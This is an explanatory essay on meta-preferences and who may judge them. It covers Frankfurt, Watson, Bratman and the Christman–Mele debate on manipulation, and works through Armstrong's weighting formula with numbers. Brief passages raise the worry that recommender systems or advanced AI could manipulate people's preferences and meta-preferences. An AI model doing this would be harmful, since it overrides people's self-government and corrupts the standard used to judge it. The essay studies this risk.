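# Meta-preferences as a standard, and how questions and advisers shape what people want

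## What are meta-preferences, and what would they have to do to settle a conflict?

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences or ways of choosing. Philosophers and economists also call it a second-order or higher-order preference. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. Wanting the cigarette is a first-order preference, meaning a preference about things or outcomes, and wanting not to want it is a meta-preference.

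The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, describes Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and has been unable to quit. Ted has a preference conflict because two of his preferences call for different choices when someone offers him a cigarette. A person also has a preference conflict when their answers on two different days, or to two wordings of one question, call for different choices.

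One proposal is to settle such conflicts by the person's meta-preferences. Ted would rather not want cigarettes, so his wish to be rid of the craving counts and the craving does not. The meta-preference then serves as the standard for deciding which of the conflicting preferences should count. With Ted this looks easy, since his wish is definite and he has had it for a while.

Conflicts like Ted's seem to be common. Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70 percent agreed that they had an issue of self-control, while 22 percent disagreed. He calls this a preliminary test. The question began by telling people that many others believe they have such an issue, which may have led some to agree.

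### Kinds of meta-preference

The simplest kind is being for or against a preference one already has. To endorse a preference is to be in favour of having it. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, set out the possibilities in a small table. (A recommender system is software that picks which films, songs or posts to show someone.)

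| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| **Likes having that preference** | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| **Dislikes having that preference** | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Ted's cigarette is a guilty pleasure, and so is a film that someone enjoys but wishes they didn't. A person who dislikes exercise, and dislikes that about themselves, has a guilty hatred. Someone who hates cruel jokes and is glad they do has a righteous hatred.

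A person can also want to have a different preference in future. Ashton and Franklin report that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, because he feels he is missing out on a whole cuisine. This is close to having a guilty hatred, but they point out that having a guilty pleasure does not imply wanting to lose it. Many people are embarrassed by their taste in films but have no plans to change it. So knowing that someone disapproves of a preference is not enough to decide whether to help them get rid of it.

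People also have preferences about how their preferences change, which Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preference-change preferences. The mushroom-hater might be happy to acquire the taste by eating at good restaurants but furious to acquire the same taste through subliminal advertising. Many people accept being changed by argument and experience but not by deception. Ashton and Franklin take manipulation to be an outside party deliberately changing someone's preferences without that person's permission, and they think it can happen even when the target knows about it and understands how it works.

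Finally, people want their choices to obey rules. The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences*, on how a machine might work out what humans want, distinguishes factors that sway a person's decisions against their wishes, such as a prejudice or a passing worry, from properties the person would like their decisions to have, such as consistency over time. General rules of consistent choice are called axioms. The best known is transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C.

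The essay illustrates another axiom with an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A waitress offers him apple or blueberry pie, and he orders apple. She comes back to say there is cherry too, and he replies that in that case he will have the blueberry. Most people would want to avoid choosing this way. If they prefer apple to blueberry, learning that there is also cherry should not make them switch to blueberry.

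But a polite guest might always take the second-largest slice of cake to avoid looking greedy. Offered large, medium and small slices, the guest takes the medium one, but once the large slice has gone, the guest takes the small one. A slice the guest was never going to eat has reversed the choice between the other two, as the cherry pie did, but the guest is behaving sensibly. According to the essay, a preference one level up can support the guest's choices even though they break the rule. Franklin and colleagues similarly treat the general wish to be consistent as a third-order preference. Meta-preferences can therefore conflict with first-order preferences and with each other.

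### Four ways for values to be messy

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, often describes human values as contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. His *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018) explains what he means by each word. He uses "values" and "preferences" more or less interchangeably.

Values are contradictory when someone holds firm opinions that conflict. Armstrong's examples include enjoying food while wanting to be thin, and being loyal to family while caring about everyone. Ted's conflict is of this kind. The person really holds both values, and the problem is how to rank them or trade them off. Meta-preferences look best suited to this kind of problem.

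Values are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion and their answer depends heavily on the wording, for instance on whether the outcomes are described as people saved or people dying. A framing effect is a change of answer caused by wording, order or presentation while the options stay the same. Ranking preferences doesn't help here, because the person may have no settled preference on either side. Whoever asks the question may partly determine the answer by how they ask it.

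Changeable values shift over time, often predictably, with social pressure, new roles in life or new information. Armstrong suspects people fail to notice most of these shifts in themselves. A person may have definite preferences at twenty and different but equally definite ones at fifty, so we need a way to decide which set counts.

Values that can change can also be manipulated. Capable humans, and potentially advanced AI, could exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push values in a chosen direction. Anyone who has a stake in the outcome and knows that Ted's meta-preferences will decide it has a reason to try to change them.

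Armstrong says there is no clear line between underdefined and contradictory values, since two vague, opposing leanings turn into a contradiction when they become definite.

A commenter on the post, zulupineapple, doubted that most of this is a mess. Wanting to eat and wanting to be thin could be two parts of one overall preference, balanced against each other. And someone who gains weight, has health problems and comes to care more about weight is responding sensibly to experience. Both points seem partly right. A balance between two wants is orderly if the person has a definite rate for trading one against the other, but much of the dispute is about whether people have one. Whether the person who gained weight is responding sensibly depends on what exactly changed, which isn't obvious.

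### Changes of belief and changes of want

Some preferences change only because a belief changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, by Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff, gives the example of a shopper who buys fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing it, she may well stop preferring the toothpaste, but she still wants healthy teeth as much as before. By contrast, someone who grows tired of one brand of mustard and starts to like another better has changed what they want without learning any new fact about mustard.

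Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), call the toothpaste sort of change derived and the mustard sort fundamental. They also give a worked example of a choice under uncertainty, which shows how hard the two can be to tell apart from outside. Somebody is deciding whether to apply to a university and puts the chance of acceptance at 40 percent. Getting in is worth 20 to them, being turned down after all that effort is worth −10, and not applying is worth 0. The expected value of applying is the average of the outcomes weighted by their chances:

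0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2

That is more than 0, so they apply. If the applicant learns that the chance is really 30 percent, the sum becomes 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1, and they don't apply. If the chance stays at 40 percent but the applicant comes to dread rejection twice as much, the sum is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−20) = −4, and they don't apply either. Both changes stop the applicant from applying, but only the second is a change in what they want.

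The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much apparent preference change, including addiction and the effects of marketing, comes from changes in information such as prices and income, while tastes stay the same. Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff doubt that this covers every case, because the formal models of belief-driven change work only under fairly strong constraints.

This distinction matters both for settling conflicts and for judging influence. If a preference rests on a mistake, correcting the mistake may be enough, without consulting a meta-preference. An adviser who tells Ted something true about lung cancer influences him differently from one who makes him ashamed of smoking, even if he quits either way. Zulupineapple suspected that much of the apparent softness in people's values is ignorance of consequences, and that someone who could live with each option for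 a while would end up with a firmer preference, less open to suggestion. That may be right for some choices, but it would be hard to test, since living with an option can also change what a person wants.

### Shifting an answer and fixing a preference

The effects of a question, a default or a piece of advice can last for different lengths of time. In a passing shift, a person's answer changes with the wording and changes back with the next wording. A lasting change happens when someone who had a definite preference comes to have a different one and keeps it, as when a child who wanted to be a firefighter grows up preferring to be a tax accountant.

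A person who had no preference, or only a weak one, can also come away with a definite and lasting one. Whoever brings this about fixes the person's preference, in the sense of setting it in place. Strohmaier and Messerli doubt that anyone browsing a film-streaming service has a preference between every possible pair of films. A viewer who settles on a ranking forms some new preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli count this as a form of preference change, but note that some formal models leave it out.

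Fixing is easy to confuse with the construction of preferences. People construct a preference when they form it while answering or choosing, rather than recalling it from memory. A constructed preference may be gone by the next day, in which case nothing has been fixed.

A single answer, taken just after the influence, cannot show which of these has happened. An investigator would need to know what the person preferred beforehand and what they still prefer some time later, once the influence is no longer present. Finding out what someone preferred beforehand usually means asking them, which may itself settle a preference that was still open.

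### What a standard would have to do

Meta-preferences could settle conflicts only if they met four requirements.

1. They give a verdict.
2. They give the same verdict when someone asks again, or asks differently.
3. They have some claim to authority over the preferences they judge.
4. They are not produced by the influence they are meant to judge.

Ted's wish gives some indication of which preference should win. A vague hope of becoming a better person might give none, and the polite guest in the cake example has meta-preferences on both sides. Franklin and colleagues hold that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order one, so settling a conflict also requires knowing how much weight the meta-preference carries. Armstrong has proposed a method for combining preferences by weight.

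Meta-preferences need to give a stable verdict because first-order preferences often don't. Franklin and colleagues write that people often resolve an unfamiliar dilemma inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue. If meta-preferences behave the same way, appealing to them just moves the framing effect up a level, and whoever words the question decides which preference wins. Someone who has learned something relevant since they were last asked can still reasonably give a new answer.

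A preference could be definite and stable and still lack the authority to overrule another. Followers of David Hume hold that reason can criticise a basic preference only for inconsistency. Some philosophers, drawing on Harry Frankfurt's theory of second-order desires, say that a first-order preference is also open to criticism when it fails to comply with a second-order one. Franklin and colleagues observe that it is itself a meta-preference to count only the preferences a person would have when calm, informed and unhurried, and that some people may feel their true preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives.

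The fourth requirement is the least obvious, and the clearest cases of it are in Sunstein's paper on nudges, which steer people's choices without taking options away. He and the economist Richard Thaler hold that a nudge should make people better off as judged by themselves. The case of Ted, a smoker, easily meets that standard. His government puts graphic pictures of disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, and he quits and is glad he did. He also wanted to quit before the pictures appeared, so his approval does not depend on them.

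Thomas's case is different. He is seriously ill and unsure whether to have an operation. If his doctor advises him to have it, stressing how much he stands to lose without it, he agrees. If the doctor instead advises against it, stressing how much he stands to lose by having it, he agrees to that. Mary likewise prefers whichever health plan is the default, cheap or expensive. Whichever way they are steered, both will say afterwards that they are better off. Sunstein accepts that their approval cannot show which outcome is better, and that somebody would have to look directly at their welfare. He thinks approval can still rule out some nudges, such as one that left Mary unhappy with her plan.

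In those cases the influence supplies a preference where there was none, but influence can also replace an existing preference. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) imagines a person who values a child-free life but is nudged by the government into adopting a child. The new parent bonds with the child and is sincerely glad of the nudge. Pettigrew still thinks the nudge was illegitimate, because the parent approves of it only as a result of having been nudged. Brainwashing is the extreme version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* names it and addiction as favourite examples of threats to self-government.

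A judgment about whether some influence on a person was acceptable should not rest on an attitude that the same influence produced. Requiring a standard free of all influence would rule out every meta-preference, since upbringing and company shape them all. Even the narrower requirement could be difficult to guarantee. Ashton and Franklin want recommender systems to respect their users' meta-preferences, but they concede that such a system might respond by changing those meta-preferences first. *Learning (meta-)preferences* raises the same worry about an ordinary interview, because the choice of questions can influence which meta-preference a person ends up endorsing.

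## Why should a preference about preferences outrank the others?

Ted has a craving and wishes to be rid of it. The usual reason for letting the wish overrule the craving is that the wish is more truly his own. Most later debate about this reason starts from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971).

### The willing and the unwilling addict

Frankfurt writes about desires rather than preferences, but he makes the same distinction between first-order and second-order ones. He uses "will" for the desire that moves someone to act. If Ted wants both to smoke and to abstain, and he lights up, the desire to smoke was his will.

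Some second-order desires have nothing to do with the will in this sense. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what the craving was like. The doctor wants to want the drug, but he has no wish to take it and might even arrange things so that he couldn't. A second-order volition, by contrast, is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt thinks such volitions are essential to being a person, and he calls a creature without them a wanton. In his view, all non-human animals and very young children are wantons, and adults sometimes act like them. A wanton can reason well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

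He then compares three people with the same addiction, all of whom will take the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the second desire to win. He fights the craving and loses every time. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted, and if the craving faded he would try to bring it back.

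The unwilling addict identifies with his desire to refrain and withdraws from the craving. So he can sensibly complain that the craving moves him against his will, although it is his own craving and nobody is forcing him. Someone who acts on the desire they want to act on has no such complaint, and so seems to be acting as themselves. Frankfurt even holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely, because he has made the craving his own by wanting it to move him to act, even though it would have done so anyway.

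Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, went further and argued that merely having a desire gives a person no reason to act on it. He imagines a man who loves his son and is horrified by a sudden desire to kill him. Many philosophers would say that the man has a weak reason to do it, which his other reasons vastly outweigh. Frankfurt thinks he has no reason at all, since he doesn't identify with the desire. The desire only gives him a problem, which he can resolve by accepting it and giving it some place among his priorities, however low, or by disowning it and giving it none.

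Applied to Ted, this would mean his craving counts for nothing, so we wouldn't need to weigh it against his wish. That seems right for the father but doubtful for Ted, who presumably enjoys his cigarettes. A person can wish they didn't enjoy something and still think the enjoyment is worth having.

Frankfurt also doesn't require a second-order volition to have any particular basis. He allows in a footnote that someone may form one capriciously and without serious thought, and that such volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences. So if they have authority, they can't get it from being well considered.

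### What backs the second order?

Watson (1975) objects in *Free Agency* that second-order volitions are just desires. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire without giving any of them a special place. He asks why someone couldn't be a wanton about their second-order desires, and not care which of those won.

Suppose Ted wants to lose his craving for cigarettes but also wishes he were relaxed enough to enjoy one without fretting. His second-order desires now conflict. If it takes a second-order desire to settle a first-order conflict, it should take a third-order desire to settle this one, and his third-order desires may conflict too. The regress arises even if all his second-order desires agree, because we can still ask why they count as what he really wants when the craving does not. If the answer is that he has a third-order desire in their favour, the same question arises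 about that desire.

Frankfurt anticipated this problem in 1971, when he wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop people from forming desires of ever higher orders. He thought a person could stop without being arbitrary by identifying decisively with a first-order desire. Such a commitment, he wrote, "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wants, without reservation, to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work can properly say that the question of whether he wants to want to want this does not arise.

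Watson objected that a decisive commitment is arbitrary if it is just a refusal to consider higher levels of preference. If it is something more, then the authority comes from the commitment rather than the level, and a person might as well commit directly to a course of action. Adrian Piper adds in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* that nobody can just decide that no questions remain. A discerning observer will still have questions if the matter is unresolved or suspect, and stopping at a level out of exhaustion gives that level no authority.

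Frankfurt conceded in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988) that being of a higher order is not enough to give a desire authority. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction*, reconstructs the argument Frankfurt offered instead, which uses the example of someone checking a sum. They could go on checking forever, but at some point they adopt the answer without reservation because they believe any further accurate check would give the same result. Frankfurt sees nothing arbitrary in stopping where there is no conflict or doubt.

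This is a better answer than the first, since it gives the person a reason to stop other than weariness. But a sum has a right answer whether or not anyone is confident of it, and repeated checks are good evidence of it because separate mistakes rarely agree. It is less clear what repeated checks on a meta-preference are evidence of. If Ted asks himself ten times whether he wants to lose his craving and answers yes each time, he has learned that his wish is steady, but a prejudice can be just as steady. Still, the argument makes decisiveness something that could prove false, because the person expects that further honest inquiry wouldn't change their mind, and they may be wrong.

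People can also make decisions that they don't really stand behind. Frankfurt therefore changed the account again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), where the person must be satisfied with the higher-order desire, meaning that they have no interest in changing it. Someone satisfied in this way, with no division among their higher-order desires, is wholehearted. Satisfaction is neither a further desire nor a decision, so it needs no higher desire to endorse it, and the regress ends.

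Rostbøll replies that the satisfied person now looks much like the wanton, who also has no interest in changing anything. Frankfurt anticipates this objection by requiring that the lack of interest come from the person's own understanding and evaluation of their condition. But Rostbøll cannot see how anyone could evaluate their condition without taking a stance on it, and taking a stance would bring the higher orders back. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, likewise accepts that both of the later replies stop the regress but denies that either is enough to make someone a person.

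That seems right about the regress, but Watson wanted more than a way to stop it. He also asked why the attitude at the stopping point represents the person. Someone may be content with their wants because they have examined them or because they never thought to. Inner harmony is also not obviously the right goal. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* criticises the idea that a healthy person is a harmonious one, and someone torn between loyalty to family and concern for strangers may be seeing their situation accurately.

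### Values and policies

Watson proposes that authority belongs to what a person values, which may differ from what they desire. A woman with a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath places no value at all on drowning the child. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends they would say define a good, fulfilling and defensible life, if they were calm and not deceiving themselves. Together with their beliefs about the facts, these values yield judgments about what to do, all things considered.

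Judgments about what is best to do are usually first-order. Watson points out that people deciding what to do normally ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, not which of their desires they would like to be moved by. If Ted judges that quitting is best, the same reasons will make him want his desire to quit to win. His meta-preference then gets its authority from that judgment.

Watson ends the regress by arguing that people can reject some of their values only from the standpoint of other values they hold. Nobody can step back from all of their values at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. This shows that everyone has to judge from some set of values, but it doesn't show that any particular set is a good one. Watson also accepts that a person's standpoint may be partly indeterminate and may contain unresolvable conflicts.

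Watson's account makes it possible to discount some meta-preferences. Someone brought up to think divorce is wicked may still feel guilty about wanting one long after they have stopped seeing any justification for their marriage. Watson classes this guilt with the appetites because it persists whatever the person judges, even though they may express it in moral language. This makes it harder to rely on asking people about their meta-preferences, because someone who says "I wish I didn't want to leave" could be expressing a considered judgment or guilt left over from their upbringing, and they may not know which.

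Giving all the authority to judgment has problems too. Watson himself conceded in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987) that people sometimes throw themselves into things they don't think best, because they are fun or thrilling, without feeling driven against their will. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, describes a husband who firmly believes that his wife's feelings matter but never thinks of them spontaneously, so he has to remind himself to consider them before agreeing to any plan. Scanlon thinks she could reasonably regret that he needs the reminder. The husband's unprompted reactions are part of what he is like, and it would be odd to say that only his corrections of them belong to him.

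Michael Bratman bases the authority of some attitudes on their role in connecting a person's life over time. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000) starts from the facts that adults reflect on their motives, form plans and policies, and see themselves as carrying out projects over long periods. In the theory Bratman built on this, a person's own standpoint consists of long-standing policies about which desires to treat as reasons. If Ted has a policy of giving no weight to his cravings for cigarettes, he refuses them because of it, plans his evenings around it and remembers adopting it. The policy therefore connects what he does now with what he did last year and intends to do next year. Bratman thinks such connections are a large part of what makes Ted the same person throughout, and that this role gives the policy its authority.

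By this test, a mere wish not to want cigarettes would carry little authority. Many of the meta-preferences people express when asked have presumably never organised any part of their lives.

Two critics question how much policies and stability can explain. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, gives the example of an unwilling addict who arranges his supply weeks ahead and keeps to the plan, while hating the addiction throughout. His intentions are stable, but they don't express where he stands. Bratman could answer that a plan to obtain a drug is not a policy of treating the craving as a reason, but that would mean stability alone doesn't give a policy its authority. De Mello Ribeiro (2022), in *Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance*, argues that people can be autonomous without such policies.

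### Preferences among preferences

A more modest view is that meta-preferences are ordinary preferences about one's own preferences, with no special authority. On this view, they matter only when an action would change or maintain a first-order preference.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey provided a way to write this down in *Preferences among Preferences* (1974). In his theory people rank propositions according to how much they want them to be true. "Ted prefers abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, so Ted can rank it like any other. Using > for "is preferred to", his position is:

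smoking > abstaining

(preferring to abstain) > (preferring to smoke)

Ted would rather smoke than abstain, and he would also rather be someone who preferred to abstain. These preferences are consistent because the first compares actions and the second compares preferences.

Made-up numbers can illustrate the modest view. Suppose that a cigarette tonight is worth 3 to Ted, after allowing for his health and everything else, and that losing the craving for good is worth 50. A clinic has a one in five chance of curing him, and the money and trouble involved count for 4 against going. Going is worth 0.2 × 50 − 4 = 6, so he should go. If refusing tonight's cigarette would have no effect on the craving, he would lose 3 and gain nothing, so he should smoke it. If refusing would raise his chance of losing the craving by ten percentage points, it would be worth 0.1 × 50 = 5, which is more than 3,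 so he should refuse. His meta-preference is a reason to work on his craving, but the craving still counts while he has it.

The comparison can also go against the meta-preference. The philosopher A. C. W. Bethel described wanting things like Porsches while also wanting to be rid of such desires, and said he might decide to get rid of the second desire instead, since it was spoiling his fun. The blog post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich making a similar point about a smoker named John. (CEV is a proposal to have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) On reflection, John may side with his wish not to want cigarettes, which adds to the pressure to quit. But that wish may wear away if he finds that his desire to smoke is stronger than his desire to have the wish.

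Frankfurt would say that weighing preferences this way misses what is wrong in the unwilling addict's case, because the addict doesn't count satisfying his craving as even a small benefit. The modest view does seem weak for cases like his, and for the father horrified by his own impulse. It seems about right for guilty pleasures such as bad films.

In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen suggested a different formal version, in which a person ranks all the possible rankings of the available options. Sen called the result a meta-ranking. Ignoring ties, three options can be ordered in six ways and five options in 120, so most people could compare only a few of the possible rankings.

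Sen's reasons for wanting meta-rankings were partly moral. Suppose two farmers share a ditch that needs clearing. Each would most like the other to do all the work. Next best is that both work, then that neither does, and worst is working alone. Each farmer does better by staying at home whatever the other does, so neither works and both get their third choice. If each had acted on a ranking that put "both work" first, and trusted the other to do the same, both would have got the second choice on their original ranking. A farmer who sees this may think it better to act on that other ranking, while still having the selfish one. Sen expected people to compromise between morality and self-interest, so he thought it useful to know how the less than ideal rankings compare with each other, as well as which ranking is best.

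Jeffrey and Sen made it possible to state a meta-preference exactly, but their notation does not settle whether it should determine what the person does, or what others do on the person's behalf.

### When someone else put the meta-preference there

The accounts so far are mostly about how a person's attitudes fit together, but attitudes can fit together perfectly because someone else arranged them. Suppose a tobacco company secretly conditions Ted until he loves being a smoker. He is now a willing addict who wants cigarettes, wants to want them and has no interest in changing, so his earlier conflict is gone.

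Frankfurt considered nearly this case in 1971. If someone deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction, he wrote, both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, though neither is solely responsible. He compared them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously* he held that people become responsible for their characters by identifying with them, whether or not they created those characters. What matters is how people try to manage themselves now, "and not the story of how we came to be" in that situation. He thought causes outside a person's control, or even blind chance, could produce a free and harmonious will.

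There is a good argument for considering only the present structure of a person's attitudes, since every attitude has some outside cause. But this view is hard to accept in cases like one from Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Ann is a philosopher whose own reflection has led her to value hard work above everything. Her colleague Beth has other interests and works less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth values just like Ann's, and afterwards Beth wholeheartedly approves of her new values. If only present structure matters, Beth's devotion to work is as much her own as Ann's is, which most people would deny.

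Mele and John Christman responded by adding a condition about how the person came to have the preference. In Christman's 1991 version, a preference is the person's own if they did not resist its development when they attended to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Their reflection must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and any influence that impairs it. Mele's condition depends less on what the person would approve. It rules out values that a person cannot shed and that they acquired through a process that bypassed their capacities for controlling their own mental life, unless they arranged the bypassing themselves. Both conditions exclude Beth's new values and Ted's new love of smoking.

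One difficulty with the historical condition is deciding whose resistance counts. If the present Ted's resistance counts, the company can also condition him to approve of the conditioning. Christman's requirement of unimpaired reflection is meant to prevent this, but thorough conditioning might leave Ted's reasoning intact and change only what he reasons from. If the earlier Ted's resistance counts, ordinary growing up may fail the test, since many rebellious teenagers would have resisted becoming the cautious adults they now are.

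A person can also keep a preference while rejecting the process that shaped it. Someone whose teachers humiliated her into practising the piano may condemn everything they did and still love music, and it would be strange to tell her that the love is not her own.

The historical condition also has trouble with people who have no past. If an exact duplicate of the conditioned Ted came into existence by accident a moment ago, no one would have manipulated him. A condition that only excludes bad histories would therefore count the duplicate's love of smoking as his own, but not Ted's identical love of smoking. A condition that required a good history would instead leave the duplicate with no preferences of his own. Defenders of the historical condition can accept the first result, but they then have to say that two people who are exactly alike inside differ in what they really want.

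*Disputing Autonomy* (2008) criticises both the structural accounts of Frankfurt and Bratman and the procedural accounts of Christman and Mele. It argues that they treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter when it is a practical one, in which people claim autonomy for themselves and dispute and settle those claims with each other.

Scanlon's essay suggests that the two sides may be partly answering different questions. He observes that people have different purposes in asking which attitudes belong to a person. One is to decide what to praise or blame the person for, and another is to say what makes an attitude part of who they are. He thinks Frankfurt drifted over the years from the first purpose towards an ideal of psychic health. Using meta-preferences as a standard is a further purpose. Even if Frankfurt is right that the conditioned Ted is responsible for what he smokes, it doesn't follow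 that the company may cite Ted's enthusiasm as a reason to keep selling to him.

The history of a preference seems to matter for that purpose, although we needn't turn it into a strict test that each preference passes or fails. Rostbøll says we also need to know how the willing addict came to be satisfied. Borrowing from the philosopher Richard Double, Rostbøll asks whether the addict is deceiving himself, whether he understands what the drug does, and whether his approval is merely an adaptation to a craving he cannot resist. An investigator could ask these questions about anyone, and the answers would come in degrees.

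Going up another level offers no protection. Stanovich warns that harmful ideas picked up from others can affect higher-order judgments as easily as lower ones. He complains that philosophers tend to treat the highest desire a person has formed as the true self. He prefers Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must repair their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. They may manage it, or they may be standing on a rotten plank. John could judge his smoking by his wish to be healthy, and later examine that wish, but each time he has to rely on something he isn't examining.

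### What authority would require

Ted's wish should overrule his craving only if it is more than a remark he made when someone asked. He would at least have to want the craving to lose, unlike the doctor who only wants to know what a craving feels like. His wish would also have to survive further honest thought, including about what he enjoys in smoking. If it rests on a judgment about how to live, he should be able to give some account of that judgment. If it is left over from a strict upbringing, he should be able to notice this and still want to keep it. It would help if the wish had already shaped what he does. He would also need to be able to learn how he came by it, while his judgment is sound, without losing confidence in it.

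Few people could show all of this for any attitude they hold, so it makes more sense to treat authority as a matter of degree. How much authority a wish needs also depends on who is acting on it. Ted can throw away his own cigarettes because of a fairly shaky wish, since he can buy more tomorrow. A friend who throws them away for him needs better grounds, including some idea of whether Ted accepts being changed in that way. A company or government that does this to thousands of people would need even better grounds.

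## How could meta-preferences be used to work out an answer?

Even if Ted's wish to be rid of his craving has some authority, we need a procedure to work out whether he should have the cigarette tonight. Stuart Armstrong proposed one in which preferences have weights and meta-preferences change those weights. Instead of using weights, economists who study inconsistent choices mostly rely on choices that stay the same however the options are presented, or on choices people later stand by.

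### Armstrong's method

In 2018 and 2019, Armstrong worked on his method for giving an AI a goal that reflects what one particular person wants, even though that person's preferences conflict. He aimed for something adequate rather than elegant because he thought elegant theories of value tend to leave out much of what people care about.

Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. A partial preference compares two situations that the person imagines as differing in only one respect. Examples are "I'd rather be rich than poor" and "this is much worse if there are witnesses around". Armstrong looks for these in people's thoughts because behaviour alone can't identify them. Ted's lighting up is consistent with wanting to smoke, but also with wanting to abstain and being bad at it. Armstrong admits that treating these thoughts as the person's preferences is an assumption that the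 facts don't force.

People have few of these thoughts in mind at any given moment, so Armstrong also counts the ones they would have in reply to short hypothetical questions. His method weights each partial preference by how strongly the person holds it. It then groups similar preferences and extends them to new situations, so that a fear of being mugged in an alley becomes a general dislike of violence and theft. Finally, it adds them all up, which Armstrong expects to produce compromises. For instance, an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

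The 2018 version has a formula. Let v be a value, meaning any statement of preference the person might agree with, such as "I want to keep slim". Its weight w(v) runs from 0 to 100. Let R be a way of scoring how things turn out, for instance by how slim the person is. The endorsement θ(v, R) runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far v favours or opposes counting R. Then:

weight of R = max(0, sum over all v of w(v) × θ(v, R))

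To score an outcome overall, multiply its score on each R by the weight of that R and add up the results.

The "max" stops the weight given to a value from falling below zero. Someone who thinks "I'm not worried about my weight" opposes counting slimness, which can reduce the weight given to slimness to zero. It shouldn't become negative, because that person doesn't want to be fat. Wanting to be fat would be a separate value, favouring the opposite score.

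Meta-preferences work in the same way, except that they favour or oppose other values. If W(v) is the weight of v after adjustment, and u stands for any value that judges v, then:

W(v) = max(0, w(v) + sum over all u of θ(u, v) × W(u))

A weak meta-preference need not beat a strong first-order one. Since θ is never below −1, a meta-preference can take away at most its own weight. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to fit some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

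In the 2019 version, Armstrong gives the calculation a starting point by ordering meta-preferences so that each one applies only to those below it. The top ones keep their original weights, and the adjustments work down from there. This avoids an endless regress, because a person has a finite number of preferences. But it doesn't answer Watson's question about why the top level should have authority, because the top preferences get their weight only from how strongly the person holds them.

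The weights also need a common scale. Armstrong provisionally proposed taking the best and worst the person could achieve on each score and treating the distance between them as one unit. A critic pointed out that two people with identical values would then get different results if one were more capable. Armstrong called the rule better than the alternatives he knew of. He also doubted that every preference should be combined by adding. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggested a formula in which the least satisfied one matters most, so that satisfying one very well can't easily make up for not satisfying another at all.

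### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Ted's craving has weight 5 and his concern for his health has weight 4, so without a meta-preference he smokes. His wish to be rid of the craving cuts its weight by a fraction m, leaving 5 × (1 − m). Health wins if

5 × (1 − m) < 4, which means m > 0.2

| m | Craving after the cut | Health | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4 | Smoke |
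| 0.2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 4 | Abstain |

In Armstrong's formula, a meta-preference of weight 1 that is wholly against the craving subtracts 1 from the craving's weight of 5, which is a cut of 0.2.

Now suppose one interviewer asks Ted whether he ever wishes he smoked less, and his mild agreement puts m at 0.1. Another asks whether he wants his children to watch him fail to quit, and his answer puts m at 0.3. Ted's craving and his concern for his health are the same in both interviews, but the first interviewer concludes that he should smoke and the second that he should abstain, because they asked different questions.

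This wouldn't happen if the craving had weight 8, because m would then have to exceed 0.5 and neither question would move it that far. So the wording matters most when the first-order preferences are nearly balanced. Unfortunately, that is also when people are most likely to want something else to settle the matter.

Armstrong was aware of the problem. He imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction and so has no weight against it. The person will come to oppose it if a description begins by saying that lazy people can cheat this way, but won't mind it if the description begins by saying that efficient people can optimise this way. Armstrong suggests averaging the weights the person would have across possible futures in which they think about the question without undue influence.

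The average can be a poor fit. If a person is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 10, the method uses 5, which is wrong in either case. For Ted, an even split between 0.1 and 0.3 averages to 0.2, which is a tie. Armstrong also wrote that defining the acceptable futures was vitally important and that he had not yet done so. Until someone does, we can't use the method to decide which of the two interviews to trust.

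### Meta-preferences that judge themselves

Some people think simple values should count for less. But this view is itself a simple value, so if it counts, it should also count for less. Armstrong also mentions the opposite case, "I want a simple moral system", which is simple too and could keep increasing its own weight.

Putting the levels in order prevents this because no preference can then judge itself or anything above it, but a general rule about simple values would no longer apply to all simple values. Two meta-preferences can also oppose each other, and then neither is obviously above the other.

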